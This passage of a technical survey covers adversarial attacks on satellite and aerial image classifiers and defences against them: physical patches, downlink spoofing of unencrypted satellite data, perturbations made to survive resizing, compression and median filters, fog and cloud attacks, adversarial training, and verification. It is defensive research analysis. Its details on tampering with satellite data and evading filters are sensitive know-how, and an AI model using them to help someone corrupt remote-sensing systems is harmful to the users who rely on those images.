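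Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main cause. One digital patch was 160 pixels wide and made for satellite images at 0.3 m per pixel, so it represented an object 48 m across. That is almost the width of the largest patch that Czaja and colleagues simulated. The printed version was 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect.

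The two approaches differ most in how they set the patch's size. Czaja and colleagues fixed its width in metres and redrew it for every image, whereas Hartnett and colleagues optimised most of their patches at a fixed width in pixels. They trained one patch at varying sizes, but it failed too. Hartnett and colleagues' detectors were only lightly trained, and they warn that their tests weren't comprehensive. The failure is good evidence that a patch made without regard to its real size is fragile, but weaker evidence that physical attacks can't work from this height.

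Other groups report successful physical attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes reduced-scale tests in which patches worked against aerial detectors. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed patterns around the target instead of on it, and report that the patterns worked in real scenes and against several detectors.

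The most recent printed test was too small to be conclusive. Shrestha and colleagues put their decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match flights over full-size vehicles. None of the 21 attacks in the intended height range succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% at the 95% confidence level, so the test can't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%. The printed test also used an object detector, and even in simulation the decal affected detectors barely more than a control decal of the same size.

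The table of printed results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the figures of Du and colleagues and credits them in its caption, and the numbers of video frames add up to the same totals. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee alongside Hartnett and colleagues as two independent signs that attacks lose strength when printed, but only Hartnett and colleagues add new physical evidence for this.

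All of these cameras were much closer than a satellite. The roof patches of Du and colleagues covered 1 m², or about 11 pixels in an image at 0.3 m per pixel. In the sharpest Sentinel-2 bands, such a patch would fill 1% of a pixel, so changing it from black to white would alter that pixel by at most 2 or 3 levels out of 255.

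## Whether a small change survives the path to the classifier

A satellite image goes through several processing steps before it reaches a classifier, and each step can weaken or remove a small change. Most digital experiments avoid this problem because researchers alter the image just before it enters the network. An attacker who alters the image earlier needs a change that survives every later step.

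### Where an attacker could step in

The order of the steps varies between satellites, but a typical path looks like this.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | The satellite measures light or radar echoes | Access to the ground, or a radio transmitter in the case of radar |
| Onboard compression | The satellite shrinks the data so that it can send more in each brief contact | Control of the satellite's software |
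| Downlink | A ground station receives the data by radio | A transmitter near the station and a convincing forged signal |
| Geometric correction | A program shifts and resamples the pixels to fit a map | Access to the processing centre's computers |
| Band merging | A program puts all bands on one grid | Access to the same computers, or to those of a data supplier |
| Tiling | A program cuts the scene into small images | Access to the supplier's or user's files |
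| Resizing | A program scales each tile to the network's input size | Access to the software around the classifier |
| Classifier | The network assigns a label | Access to the network's input, and often to the label as well |

The downlink may be easier to attack than expected. In *Firefly*, Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023) studied NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, which send their data without encryption or proof of origin. They estimate that equipment costing less than $1,000 could overpower the real signal at a ground station and replace it with a forged one.

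The experiment ran edited archive data through a copy of NASA's software, which maps forest fires from infrared readings, without transmitting anything. The edits could add fires to the map or remove existing ones. Removal was easier because it only required setting the infrared readings to a roughly uniform value. An attacker can also pick out individual pixels, because the data packets follow the satellite's scan in a predictable order.

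These edits erase the heat that the software is supposed to find, so they aren't adversarial examples. But the same access would let an attacker change a few pixels to fool a classifier, if the change survived geometric correction and the processing steps after it.

The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a supervised test in which a team from Thales Alenia Space broke into restricted parts of the experimental satellite OPS-SAT and replaced an image from its camera. The team had inside information and permission to run its own software on the satellite, which no other ESA satellite allows.

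A radar satellite's sensor can pick up other radio signals along with its own echoes. The head of the radar operator Capella Space told Via Satellite (2024) that the company had seen interference with its imaging data. Spoiling a radar image with interference is probably much easier than changing eight chosen pixels.

### If you can edit the file, why change one pixel?

Someone who can write to the final image file could replace the whole image, as the Thales team did. Someone with access to the classifier's computer could often change the label directly. This is a serious objection to treating few-pixel attacks as a practical threat.

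A small change can escape human review, because an analyst may notice a picture of the wrong place but miss a single odd pixel. An analyst who compares the image with its label may still notice that the label is wrong, so the attacker benefits mainly where people glance at the images but leave the labelling to the classifier.

Automatic checks can also make it harder to replace an image. NASA's software locates each reading by matching the visible-light image to a terrain map, so an invented landscape would probably fail. Salkield and colleagues therefore consider it easiest to modify genuine data. However, an old image of the same place could pass this check without any adversarial perturbation.

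Exact checks also detect a small change as easily as a large one. If two ground stations compare their copies of the same data, or if the satellite signs its data cryptographically, one altered pixel reveals tampering just as a new image would. Salkield and colleagues recommend both measures.

The other reply is that the weakness matters even without an attacker. A classifier that changes its label because of one pixel relies on details it should ignore, and faulty detector elements or transmission errors can also change pixels. But such faults aren't aimed at the most sensitive pixel. In the locality test by Vargas and Su, moving a successful change to a random pixel fooled the network on at most 5% of the photographs. An accidental fault would therefore change a label far less often than an optimised attack does.

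### What resizing does to one pixel

Turning one black pixel white changes its value by 255 levels. If a program then halves the image's width and height by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, the change shrinks to 255/4, or about 64 levels. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, which reduces the width and height to a quarter, leaves about 16 levels. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, so the change either remains in full or disappears.

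| Resizing method | One pixel up by 255 | Every pixel up by 8 | Every pixel up or down by 8 at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 2 × 2 | 64 levels | 8 levels | about 3 levels on average |
| Average of 4 × 4 | 16 levels | 8 levels | about 1.6 levels on average |
| Nearest neighbour, one pixel in 4 | 255 levels or nothing | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| Nearest neighbour, one pixel in 16 | 255 levels or nothing | 8 levels | 8 levels |

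Averaging preserves a dense perturbation if neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, but weakens it if they change in opposite directions. A fine checkerboard of +8 and −8, for example, would average to zero.

An attacker who knows the resizing method can adapt the perturbation to it. Under averaging, they can fill an entire 2 × 2 block, which preserves the full 255-level change but requires changing four pixels. Under nearest-neighbour resizing, they can choose a pixel that the program keeps. A search like the one-pixel attack would find such pixels without knowing the resizing method if the attacker submitted each candidate at the start of the processing chain, because changes to discarded pixels would not affect the classifier's confidence.

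Resizing in practice is often less drastic. UC Merced tiles are 256 pixels wide, and many networks take inputs 224 pixels wide. Plain bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. At these sizes, changing one old pixel by 255 levels changes the most affected new pixel by between 64 and 220 levels, depending on the old pixel's position.

EuroSAT tiles are only 64 pixels wide and need enlarging for such a network, so each original pixel covers the area of about 12 new ones. An attack that changes a few pixels in the original tile would reach the network as a small patch, so resizing would be less likely to remove it.

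Geometric correction comes earlier and can also spread a change. If it shifts the image by half a pixel in both directions, bilinear resampling leaves a change of about 64 levels in each of four pixels. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks afterwards leaves about 64 levels in one pixel if all four fall into the same block, or about 16 in each of four pixels if they fall into four different blocks.

### Compression and smoothing

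JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block with 64 numbers, one for average brightness and 63 for patterns from coarse to fine. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 50, a medium setting, the standard steps for brightness range from 10 for a coarse pattern to 121 for a fine one.

If an attack randomly moves every pixel in a flat grey block up or down by 5 levels, each of the 64 numbers typically changes by about 5 too. This is usually less than half a step, so the rounding removes nearly all of the perturbation. More can survive in a textured block, where some numbers are already close to a rounding threshold.

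A strong change to one pixel survives much better. At JPEG quality 50, a single white pixel on a black background has a brightness of about 230 after compression if it is in the corner of its block, and about 240 if it is near the centre. The surrounding pixels show ripples of roughly 10 to 20 levels. Colour changes survive less well because JPEG compression commonly averages colour over 2 × 2 pixels before rounding. Satellites often use other compression methods, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effects of compression on board.

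Results for dense perturbations are mixed. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, PGD and AutoAttack each fooled ResNet50 on every UC Merced test image that it had classified correctly. After JPEG compression at quality 50, PGD still succeeded on 21.6% of those images and AutoAttack on 28.1%. In contrast, *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* reports that JPEG compression at the same quality did little to stop BIM on the same dataset.

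The BIM result is surprising because the perturbation was small. Five steps of 0.5% of the full range could change each value by at most about 6 levels, and rounding should remove most of a change that size from a flat block. Differences in attack strength may still explain why the two studies disagree, but the first study doesn't state a perturbation limit for PGD or AutoAttack.

Both studies also tested total variation minimisation, a form of smoothing. It discards some pixels at random, then rebuilds the image to match the remaining pixels closely while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. On DenseNet121, this reduced attack success rates from 100% to 23.8% for PGD and 22.8% for AutoAttack. It was also effective against BIM in the cloud study.

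Neither study compressed or smoothed images with only a few changed pixels. Simple arithmetic suggests that JPEG would often leave a strong one-pixel change intact, but that smoothing would weaken it more. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces a change of 255 levels to about 28. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removes a lone bright pixel from a flat background.

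### Clouds found by differential evolution

If processing removes fine detail, an attacker can use a coarser pattern. The 2024 cloud attack does this by placing artificial clouds over the scene. It uses differential evolution, like the one-pixel attack, but each candidate describes a cloud instead of a pixel.

Each candidate is a set of 58 numbers that define a cloud. A small network turns 52 of them into the cloud's shape at five scales. Five more set the mix of scales, and the last sets the thickness. The search looks for a cloud that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, with a penalty for changing the image too much. It stops when the predicted label changes or after 3,000 queries.

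Across eight networks, the attack succeeded on an average of 90.72% of the correctly classified UC Merced images and 94.73% of those from NWPU-RESISC45. Successful attacks took an average of 207 queries on UC Merced and 149 on NWPU-RESISC45, compared with more than 12,000 for the one-pixel attack on photographs.

These low query counts make it hard to judge how much the search contributes. Each generation contains 100 clouds, so a typical success came very early, when the clouds were still close to random. If each random cloud had a 2% chance of changing the label, independently of the others, a set of 100 would include at least one success about 87% of the time. Testing the same number of random clouds would show how much differential evolution adds.

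### How FogFool makes and optimises fog

FogFool, introduced in April 2026 in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, covers the image with fog and uses gradients to adjust the fog. Both attacks start from Perlin noise, a computer graphics method for drawing natural-looking textures.

1. Lay a grid over the image and give each grid corner an arrow that points in a random direction.
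2. For each pixel, take the four corners of its grid square. At each corner, compute the dot product of the arrow and the line from the corner to the pixel. The result is positive if the pixel lies in the arrow's direction and negative if it lies behind it.
3. Blend the four results, giving nearer corners more weight. The weights follow the curve 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t runs from 0 to 1 across the square, so that no seams appear between squares.
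4. Repeat this on finer grids and add the layers together. FogFool uses six layers, each twice as fine and half as strong as the one before.

For example, all four corners of a square have equal weight for a pixel at its center. If the corners' results are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the noise value is the average, 0.25.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, FogFool turns the noise pattern C into whitish fog and blends it with the original image x:

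F = 0.8 · C + 0.2, and x′ = 0.6 · F + 0.4 · x.

It then takes 20 gradient steps with momentum. Each step moves every value of C by one level out of 255 in the direction that raises the loss, then blurs C slightly to keep the fog smooth.

The optimised part of the fog is faint. Twenty steps can change C by at most 20 levels, and the two formulas reduce this to 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6 levels in the final image. FogFool therefore combines heavy random fog with a dense perturbation of under 10 levels.

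The fog also makes that perturbation stronger relative to the scene. The original scene keeps only 40% of its contrast, so 9.6 levels are like 24 levels in a clear image. With random fog of this density alone, most networks kept over 90% of their usual accuracy. A useful comparison would be to attack randomly fogged images with PGD limited to 10 levels. If that worked as well as the shaped fog, the shaping would matter less than the loss of contrast.

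### FogFool on unknown networks

The FogFool tests used a fifth of UC Merced and a fifth of NWPU-RESISC45, excluding the latter's cloud class, and counted only images that the network had classified correctly. With access to the target's gradients, FogFool succeeded on 96.79% of these images from UC Merced and 99.96% from NWPU-RESISC45, slightly less often than PGD.

The fog attack's claimed advantage is on networks the attacker hasn't seen. The researchers made the fog using ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 together, then tested it on five other networks. The strongest competing attack on average was TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM that blurs the gradient before using it.

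| Target | UC Merced, FogFool | UC Merced, TI-FGSM | NWPU, FogFool | NWPU, TI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 44.20% | 19.41% | 74.64% | 48.44% |
| VGG16 | 41.84% | 40.56% | 76.13% | 73.67% |
| ResNet101 | 56.75% | 61.75% | 89.13% | 86.96% |
| DenseNet201 | 56.52% | 62.40% | 91.31% | 87.59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.61% | 68.89% | 87.49% | 84.63% |
| Average | 51.58% | 50.60% | 83.74% | 76.25% |

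FogFool's lead depends heavily on AlexNet, the oldest of the five networks. Without AlexNet, FogFool would trail TI-FGSM on UC Merced by 5 percentage points, and its lead on NWPU-RESISC45 would shrink from 7.5 points to about 3. The comparison may also be uneven, because FogFool has no overall limit on how much it can change a pixel and the researchers don't state the limits they set for the other attacks.

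They say the fog transfers well because it is smooth and disturbs broad features that many networks share. TI-FGSM came second, which fits this explanation because blurring the gradient also makes perturbations smoother.

### FogFool after compression and smoothing

JPEG compression at quality 50 cut FogFool's success rate against ResNet50 on the UC Merced images from 96.62% to 30.1%. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.1% after the same compression. The difference is about 8 of 385 images and could easily be due to chance.

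The smoothing result is much clearer. On DenseNet121, FogFool still succeeded on 68.3% of the images after smoothing, about three times the rate for PGD or AutoAttack. But the network might have misclassified some of these images even without an optimised pattern, because the fog removes most of the contrast and smoothing then removes fine detail. Testing the network on smoothed images with ordinary random fog would show how much of the 68.3% comes from the optimised pattern.

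The researchers argue that coarse patterns survive because compression and smoothing mainly remove fine detail. This makes sense for smoothing, but the cloud study suggests that under JPEG compression, structured patterns such as clouds may lose more of their effect than BIM's pixel-by-pixel changes do.

Part of this disagreement could come from when the attacks stop. The cloud search ends as soon as the label changes, which can leave the image just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance may restore the correct label. FogFool always takes 20 steps and can push the image further past the boundary. To compare how well the patterns themselves survive, researchers would need to start with images that the network mislabels with equal confidence.

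### Does visible fog count as a small change?

FogFool's fog is large by the usual measures. It changes nearly every pixel, often by far more than 10 levels. Medium-density fog (C = 0.5) raises a dark pixel from 50 to about 112. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* acknowledges that its clouds also have larger L2 and L-infinity norms than the perturbations of competing attacks, but argues that they look more natural.

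That goal is reasonable if the attacker mainly wants to avoid suspicion, since a person might dismiss fog as weather but question a bright yellow pixel. However, both studies base this on how their example images look, and neither tested whether people notice anything wrong. Calling the fog a large perturbation that may look innocent is clearer than calling it small.

An image altered to look foggy might never reach the classifier, because users of satellite images often discard cloudy ones, as Czaja and colleagues did when they chose their scenes. An analyst could also check for the fog in another satellite's image from the same hour.

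The word "physically" in the FogFool paper's title refers to the fog's appearance. Nobody can control real fog to within a few intensity levels per pixel, and all the tests used edited files. The objection that an attacker needs access to the image file therefore applies to FogFool as much as to the one-pixel attack.

### One changed entry in a compressed file

An attacker can make a very small edit to a compressed image file that causes a much larger change in the picture. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification*, using CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

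Vector quantisation compresses an image by cutting it into small blocks and replacing each with the closest match from a fixed list, the codebook. The file stores only each match's position in that list, called its index. If the blocks are 4 × 4 pixels, changing one index can alter 16 pixels.

The attack searches for the best change with differential evolution, using 50 candidates and 50 generations. As in the one-pixel attack, each candidate has five numbers, two for the position and three for the new values. The three values are separate indices for the red, green and blue layers, so changing "one index" can alter up to three numbers at one position.

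Neighbouring numbers in an ordinary codebook can stand for completely different blocks, which is a problem for differential evolution because it searches near good candidates. Fan and colleagues therefore sort the codebook first, so that similar blocks get similar numbers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, random search | CIFAR-10, unsorted codebook | CIFAR-10, sorted codebook | Fashion MNIST, sorted codebook |
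| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 36.0% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 93.6% |
| NiN | 48.0% | 50.4% | 56.4% | 23.0% |
| VGG16 | 47.4% | 48.4% | 52.8% | 64.8% |

Random search already does well, and sorting the codebook accounts for most of the improvement over it. The average success rate over both datasets is 55.9%, and the average confidence in the wrong label is 77.4%. The abstract mistakenly presents these two figures as the success rates on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST.

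Fan and colleagues don't say whether they excluded images that the networks already misclassified. NiN, for instance, was 78.22% accurate on CIFAR-10. If all its errors on the original images counted as successes, the attack would have flipped about 44% of the correctly classified images instead of 56.4%.

They conclude that the one-pixel attack succeeds more often than their one-index attack, but they use older one-pixel rates on NiN and VGG16 for the comparison. The final rates on the original CIFAR-10 are only about half as high, which would reverse the ranking. The reversed ranking would also be easier to explain, because the one-index attack can change a whole block of pixels.

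The experiment doesn't cover satellite images or JPEG, which rounds each number separately and has no codebook of blocks. But changes to a JPEG file can spread even further. Standard JPEG files store each block's average brightness as a difference from the previous block, so changing one difference can brighten or darken every block after it, until the next point where the running total resets. The number of pixels a perturbation changes (its L0 size) therefore doesn't show how much of the file an attacker had to change.

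## Adversarial training, filtering and detection

Resizing and compression sometimes remove a small perturbation by accident, but operators can also defend a classifier deliberately by training it on adversarial examples, filtering images before classification or trying to detect altered ones. Adversarial training raises accuracy under faint whole-image attacks, though the measured gain depends heavily on the attack used in the test. Few-pixel attacks need other defences, and there is very little evidence on how well those work for satellite images.

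### A worst case for every training image

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make the average loss over the training images small. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the worst altered version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over r in S of J(f(x + r; θ), y) ].

Here f is the network, E is the average over training images x with labels y, J is the loss, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as those that change no value by more than 8 levels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates the solution.

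1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Attack each image, usually with several steps of PGD against the network in its current state.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and return to step 1 with a new batch.

Adversarial training has to repeat the attack for every batch, because a perturbation made for an earlier version of the network may no longer be the most damaging one. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven backward passes instead of one.

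For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. In the earlier river example, the worst change of 4 levels cut river's lead over highway from 2 points to 0.07. Adversarial training would compute the loss at the 0.07 lead, and could lower that loss by widening the lead or by shrinking the weights that the attack exploits.

This loop has many variants. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes some that give more weight to images near the decision boundary. Others use the outputs of a normally trained network as a guide, to lose less accuracy on unaltered images.

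### Results on overhead images

The usual measure of a defence is accuracy under attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) defines it as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to flip. If a network's accuracy falls from 80% to 30% under attack, the attack flipped 50 of every 80 correct answers, a success rate of 62.5%.

*Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Du and Zhang, 2021) was the first paper to try adversarial training on satellite scene classifiers. It reports that the training significantly increased resistance on three datasets of sharp images, but the abstract gives no accuracies. The defence was tested only against FGSM, according to *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey with the same first author. This is a minimum test, since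 a network that passes it may still fail against an attack with more steps. A network that fails it can't be called robust in any meaningful sense, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

Tasneem and Islam (2024), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness of AI Models in Remote Sensing*, used PGD to attack a small network with three convolutional layers. With ordinary training, the network classified 88% of unaltered EuroSAT tiles correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when PGD could change each value by up to 4 levels. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 30.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered tiles to 80.5%. At 10 levels, the benefit almost disappeared.

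Tasneem and Islam also tried training the network to keep its explanations stable. They drew heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each image's label and penalised differences between the maps for the original and attacked images. In some runs they added SaliencyMix, which pastes the most important part of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | PGD, 10 levels |
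| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroSAT | Adversarial training | 80.5% | 1.5% |
| EuroSAT | Stable explanations and adversarial training | 48.4% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT | Stable explanations and SaliencyMix | 80% | 22.1% |
| AID | Adversarial training | 61% | 1.9% |
| AID | Stable explanations and adversarial training | 40.7% | 6.7% |
| AID | Stable explanations and SaliencyMix | 46.8% | 5.7% |

The PGD figures in the third row are probably too high, so the trade-off may be less favourable than it looks. For one of the networks trained with SaliencyMix, Tasneem and Islam report 24% accuracy on EuroSAT under PGD and only 18.3% under FGSM with the same perturbation limit. PGD can make any change that FGSM can, so a well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much damage. This suggests that their PGD attack missed damaging perturbations, though they take the FGSM result as a sign that robustness carries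 over to other attacks. The network's accuracy without an attack was also low compared with the 98.57% that Helber and colleagues reached on EuroSAT with ResNet-50.

*Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures. Its method trains a network to produce features that don't reveal whether an image has been altered. On SIRI-WHU, the method's accuracy was 86.1% on unaltered images and 85.4% on altered ones. Ordinary training reached 63.1% on altered images, and adversarial training reached 77.5%. On RSSCN7, a Google Earth dataset with seven classes, adversarial training raised accuracy only slightly over ordinary training, from 74.3% to 75.4%, while the new method reached 83.6%.

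The undefended network kept 74.3% accuracy, which suggests the attack was weak. Li and colleagues used FGSM and a single-step version of PGD, which is little more than FGSM. They also describe preparing altered images at several strengths, training on one strength and testing on the others. If they made those images once, instead of attacking each trained network, the test measured transfer and gives little evidence of how the defended network would perform against an attacker with access to it.

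The strongest tests used hyperspectral images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adversarially trained ResNet-18 on several standard scenes and attacked it with 50-step PGD, Carlini and Wagner's method and AutoAttack.

| Scene | No attack | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavia | 97.09% | 75.33% | 90.53% | 72.85% |
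| Houston | 92.50% | 34.20% | 83.85% | 27.52% |
| Washington | 88.14% | 77.92% | 80.32% | 77.77% |

On Houston, the defence would seem almost completely effective if tested only with Carlini and Wagner's method, but AutoAttack left barely a quarter of the labels correct.

Zhang and colleagues also applied adversarial training to six networks designed to be robust, on four scenes. Accuracy under PGD rose in all 24 cases, by 1 to 20 percentage points. Normal accuracy rose in 14 of them and never fell by more than 1.7 points, so adversarial training doesn't always cause the heavy loss of normal accuracy that Tasneem and Islam found on EuroSAT.

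But overall accuracy can hide poor results on individual classes. After adversarial training on the Pavia scene, the classifier mistook several classes for meadows, and bare soil accounted for a disproportionate share of these errors. The researchers did not find errors concentrated in one class on EuroSAT or on SAT-4, another optical dataset. They attribute the pattern on Pavia to strong correlations between hyperspectral bands, which let a perturbation distort the whole spectrum.

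*Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning-Based Overhead Imaging* (Braun, Reisman and colleagues, 2022) compared checking results against outside information about activity in the area, analysing the network's internal features, and using biologically inspired techniques. The last worked best, with improvements of up to 34.6% over ordinary data augmentation and 80.4% over no augmentation-based defence. These percentages are hard to use because the abstract gives no accuracies and doesn't name the attack. From a starting accuracy of 10%, for example, an 80.4% improvement could mean a rise to about 18% if it is relative, or to about 90% if it is in percentage points.

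Adversarial training also seems to help object detectors. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) reports that it substantially raised mean average precision under PGD on DIOR, a collection of overhead images, and that accuracy on unaltered images was high.

The extra computation would be easier to justify if adversarial training also improved a classifier's performance in ordinary use, for example in regions missing from its training data. Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) tested this on public datasets in *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing*. Robustness to attacks seemed unrelated to how well a network generalised to new places or avoided overfitting. They also consider attacks no threat in most remote-sensing applications, which leaves little reason to use the defence without a specific attacker to guard against.

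### Why training on faint changes need not stop one strong pixel

If adversarial training limits changes to 8 levels per value, it excludes nearly every one-pixel attack that Su and colleagues found. Those attacks changed the chosen pixel by 123 levels or more on average.

Robustness to faint changes could carry over to single-pixel changes. Two hypothetical linear classifiers for a greyscale tile of 64 × 64 pixels can be used to examine this. In both, the correct class leads by 2 points and the absolute weights add up to 40. Classifier A spreads this total evenly across all the pixels, while Classifier B gives one pixel a weight of 3 and spreads the rest across the others.

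| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest weight | 0.01 | 3 |
| Lead after the worst change of 8 levels to every pixel | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lead after the worst full-range change to one pixel | 1.99 | −1 |

A and B withstand the dense attack equally well, so adversarial training with this limit assigns them the same loss and doesn't favor A, even though altering one pixel is enough to change B's prediction. In a deep network, dense adversarial training may also reduce sensitivity to single pixels, but that would need to be measured.

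The trainer could instead use a sparse attack in step 2 of the loop, but differential evolution would be extremely slow. It needed about 16,000 queries per image on average against one of the CIFAR-10 networks. At that rate, one pass through 18,900 EuroSAT training tiles would take some 300 million queries, whereas ten-step PGD would need 189,000 gradient computations for the same pass. A faster sparse attack, such as the trained generator that Wan and colleagues used on radar images, might make sparse adversarial training practical.

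### Median filtering and what it erases

Suppose an attacker sets one pixel in a dull field to 255, and a median filter then replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 window around it.

| Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 102 | 99 |
| 101 | 255 | 103 |
| 98 | 100 | 102 |

In order, the nine values are 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 102, 103 and 255. The median is the fifth, 101, and it replaces the centre value, which removes the attacker's change. The median would still be 101 if the attacker had chosen 150, because only the order of the values matters.

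To get a bright pixel through this filter in a flat area, an attacker needs at least five bright pixels in the same 3 × 3 window. A plus sign of five pixels leaves exactly one bright pixel after filtering.

A median filter reduces the number of pixel positions useful to an attacker, but near edges, changing one pixel can still alter the filtered image. At the corner of a bright roof, for example, a 3×3 window might hold four roof pixels at 200, including the centre, and five ground pixels at 50, so the median is 50. If the attacker raises one ground pixel to 255, five of the nine values are bright and the median rises to 200. The filtered value at the centre changes by 150 levels, even though the attacker didn't alter that pixel.

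On satellite images, the filter may also remove details the classifier needs. At 10 m per pixel, a large house or a pond may fill a single pixel. A straight road one pixel wide occupies three of the nine values in a window, so the filter erases it, whereas a road two pixels wide occupies six and remains. EuroSAT has a highway class, and many roads are close to the width at which the filter erases them. On UC Merced, the window is less than 1 m across, so the loss would be much smaller.

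Single bright pixels can be even more important with other sensors. A small forest fire may brighten only one pixel of an infrared image, and the scattering centres that help distinguish vehicles in a radar image often fill fewer than five pixels in a window. Retraining the network on filtered images would help it adapt to the blur, but couldn't restore an object that the filter removed.

### Restoring only the suspicious pixel

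Morshed and colleagues list pixel restoration among the main defences against one-pixel attacks and name selective pixel recovery as a research priority. Selective recovery aims to find the altered pixel and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

A simple version compares each pixel with the median of its eight neighbours and replaces it only if the difference exceeds a threshold, say 80 levels. In the grid above, the neighbours' median is 100.5 and the centre differs from it by 154.5, so the program replaces the centre. This method keeps small differences in texture that a filter replacing every pixel would remove.

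An attacker who knows the threshold can choose a value of 180, which differs by 79.5, so the program leaves it in place. This weakens the attack somewhat, and the one-pixel attack on pathology images succeeded less often when it also had to match the surrounding colours. The program would also erase real features that exceed the threshold, such as a white roof in a dark field.

More elaborate versions use a model of what normal images look like. *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (2023) describes a method that adjusts a suspicious image until it scores as more plausible under such a model. The method limits the size of the correction for faint attacks but not for patches, because undoing a strong change takes an equally strong correction. Without the limit, the method can more easily repaint a genuine but unusual object.

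Knowledge of the sensor could reduce these mistakes. Sentinel-2's 60 m bands can't record a sharp change in a single 10 m pixel, so a program could flag such a change without deleting any real object. An attacker who knew about this check would then change only the 10 m bands.

### Proving that no few-pixel change works

A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, because another search might have succeeded. Verification means trying to prove that no permitted change to a given image would alter its classification. The number of pixel sets to check grows very quickly with the number of pixels an attacker may change.

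| Image | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 9.3 × 10¹² |
| EuroSAT, 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| UC Merced, 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 2.1 billion | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10²² |

Each set also allows many colours. A EuroSAT tile with three bands has about 69 billion possible one-pixel changes (4,096 × 256³), and trying them all at 10,000 images per second would take 80 days. A radar image of 128 × 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels has only 4.2 million, which would take seven minutes. Anyone with the classifiers from the eight-pixel radar experiment could therefore count exactly how many MSTAR images have a one-pixel change that alters their classification.

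For colour images, a verifier can check all colours at one position together by calculating the lowest and highest result that each part of the network could produce as the pixel varies over its full range. If a filter's output is −1 when the pixel is black and 2 when it is white, the range is −1 to 2, which becomes 0 to 2 after the network replaces negative values with zero. The verifier carries these ranges through to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no colour at that position can change the label. If the ranges overlap, the verifier needs a slower, exact method, because the ranges are often wider than the values the network can reach and the pixel may still be harmless.

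For larger sets of pixels, one proof can cover many sets at once. If no change to a certain ten pixels can flip the label, then no change to any two of them can either, so one proof covers 45 pairs. Covering every pair in a EuroSAT tile would take at least 186,000 such proofs, instead of 8.4 million if each pair were checked separately. Calzone, a verifier that Shapira and colleagues published in 2023, uses this method. They tested it on small images for changes to up to five pixels. It typically took minutes, but the hardest cases took hours.

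In 2020, Levine and Feizi instead used a classifier that labels many copies of an image, each showing only a random selection of its pixels, and returns the most common label. If each copy shows 5% of the pixels, five altered pixels affect at most 1 − 0.95⁵ of the copies, or about 23%. Changing any five pixels therefore can't overturn a label that has more than 73% of the votes. This guarantee has a small chance of error because the votes come from a random sample. Half of the images had guarantees of at least 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. Because each copy shows very little of the image, accuracy could fall severely on scenes where a few pixels carry the evidence.

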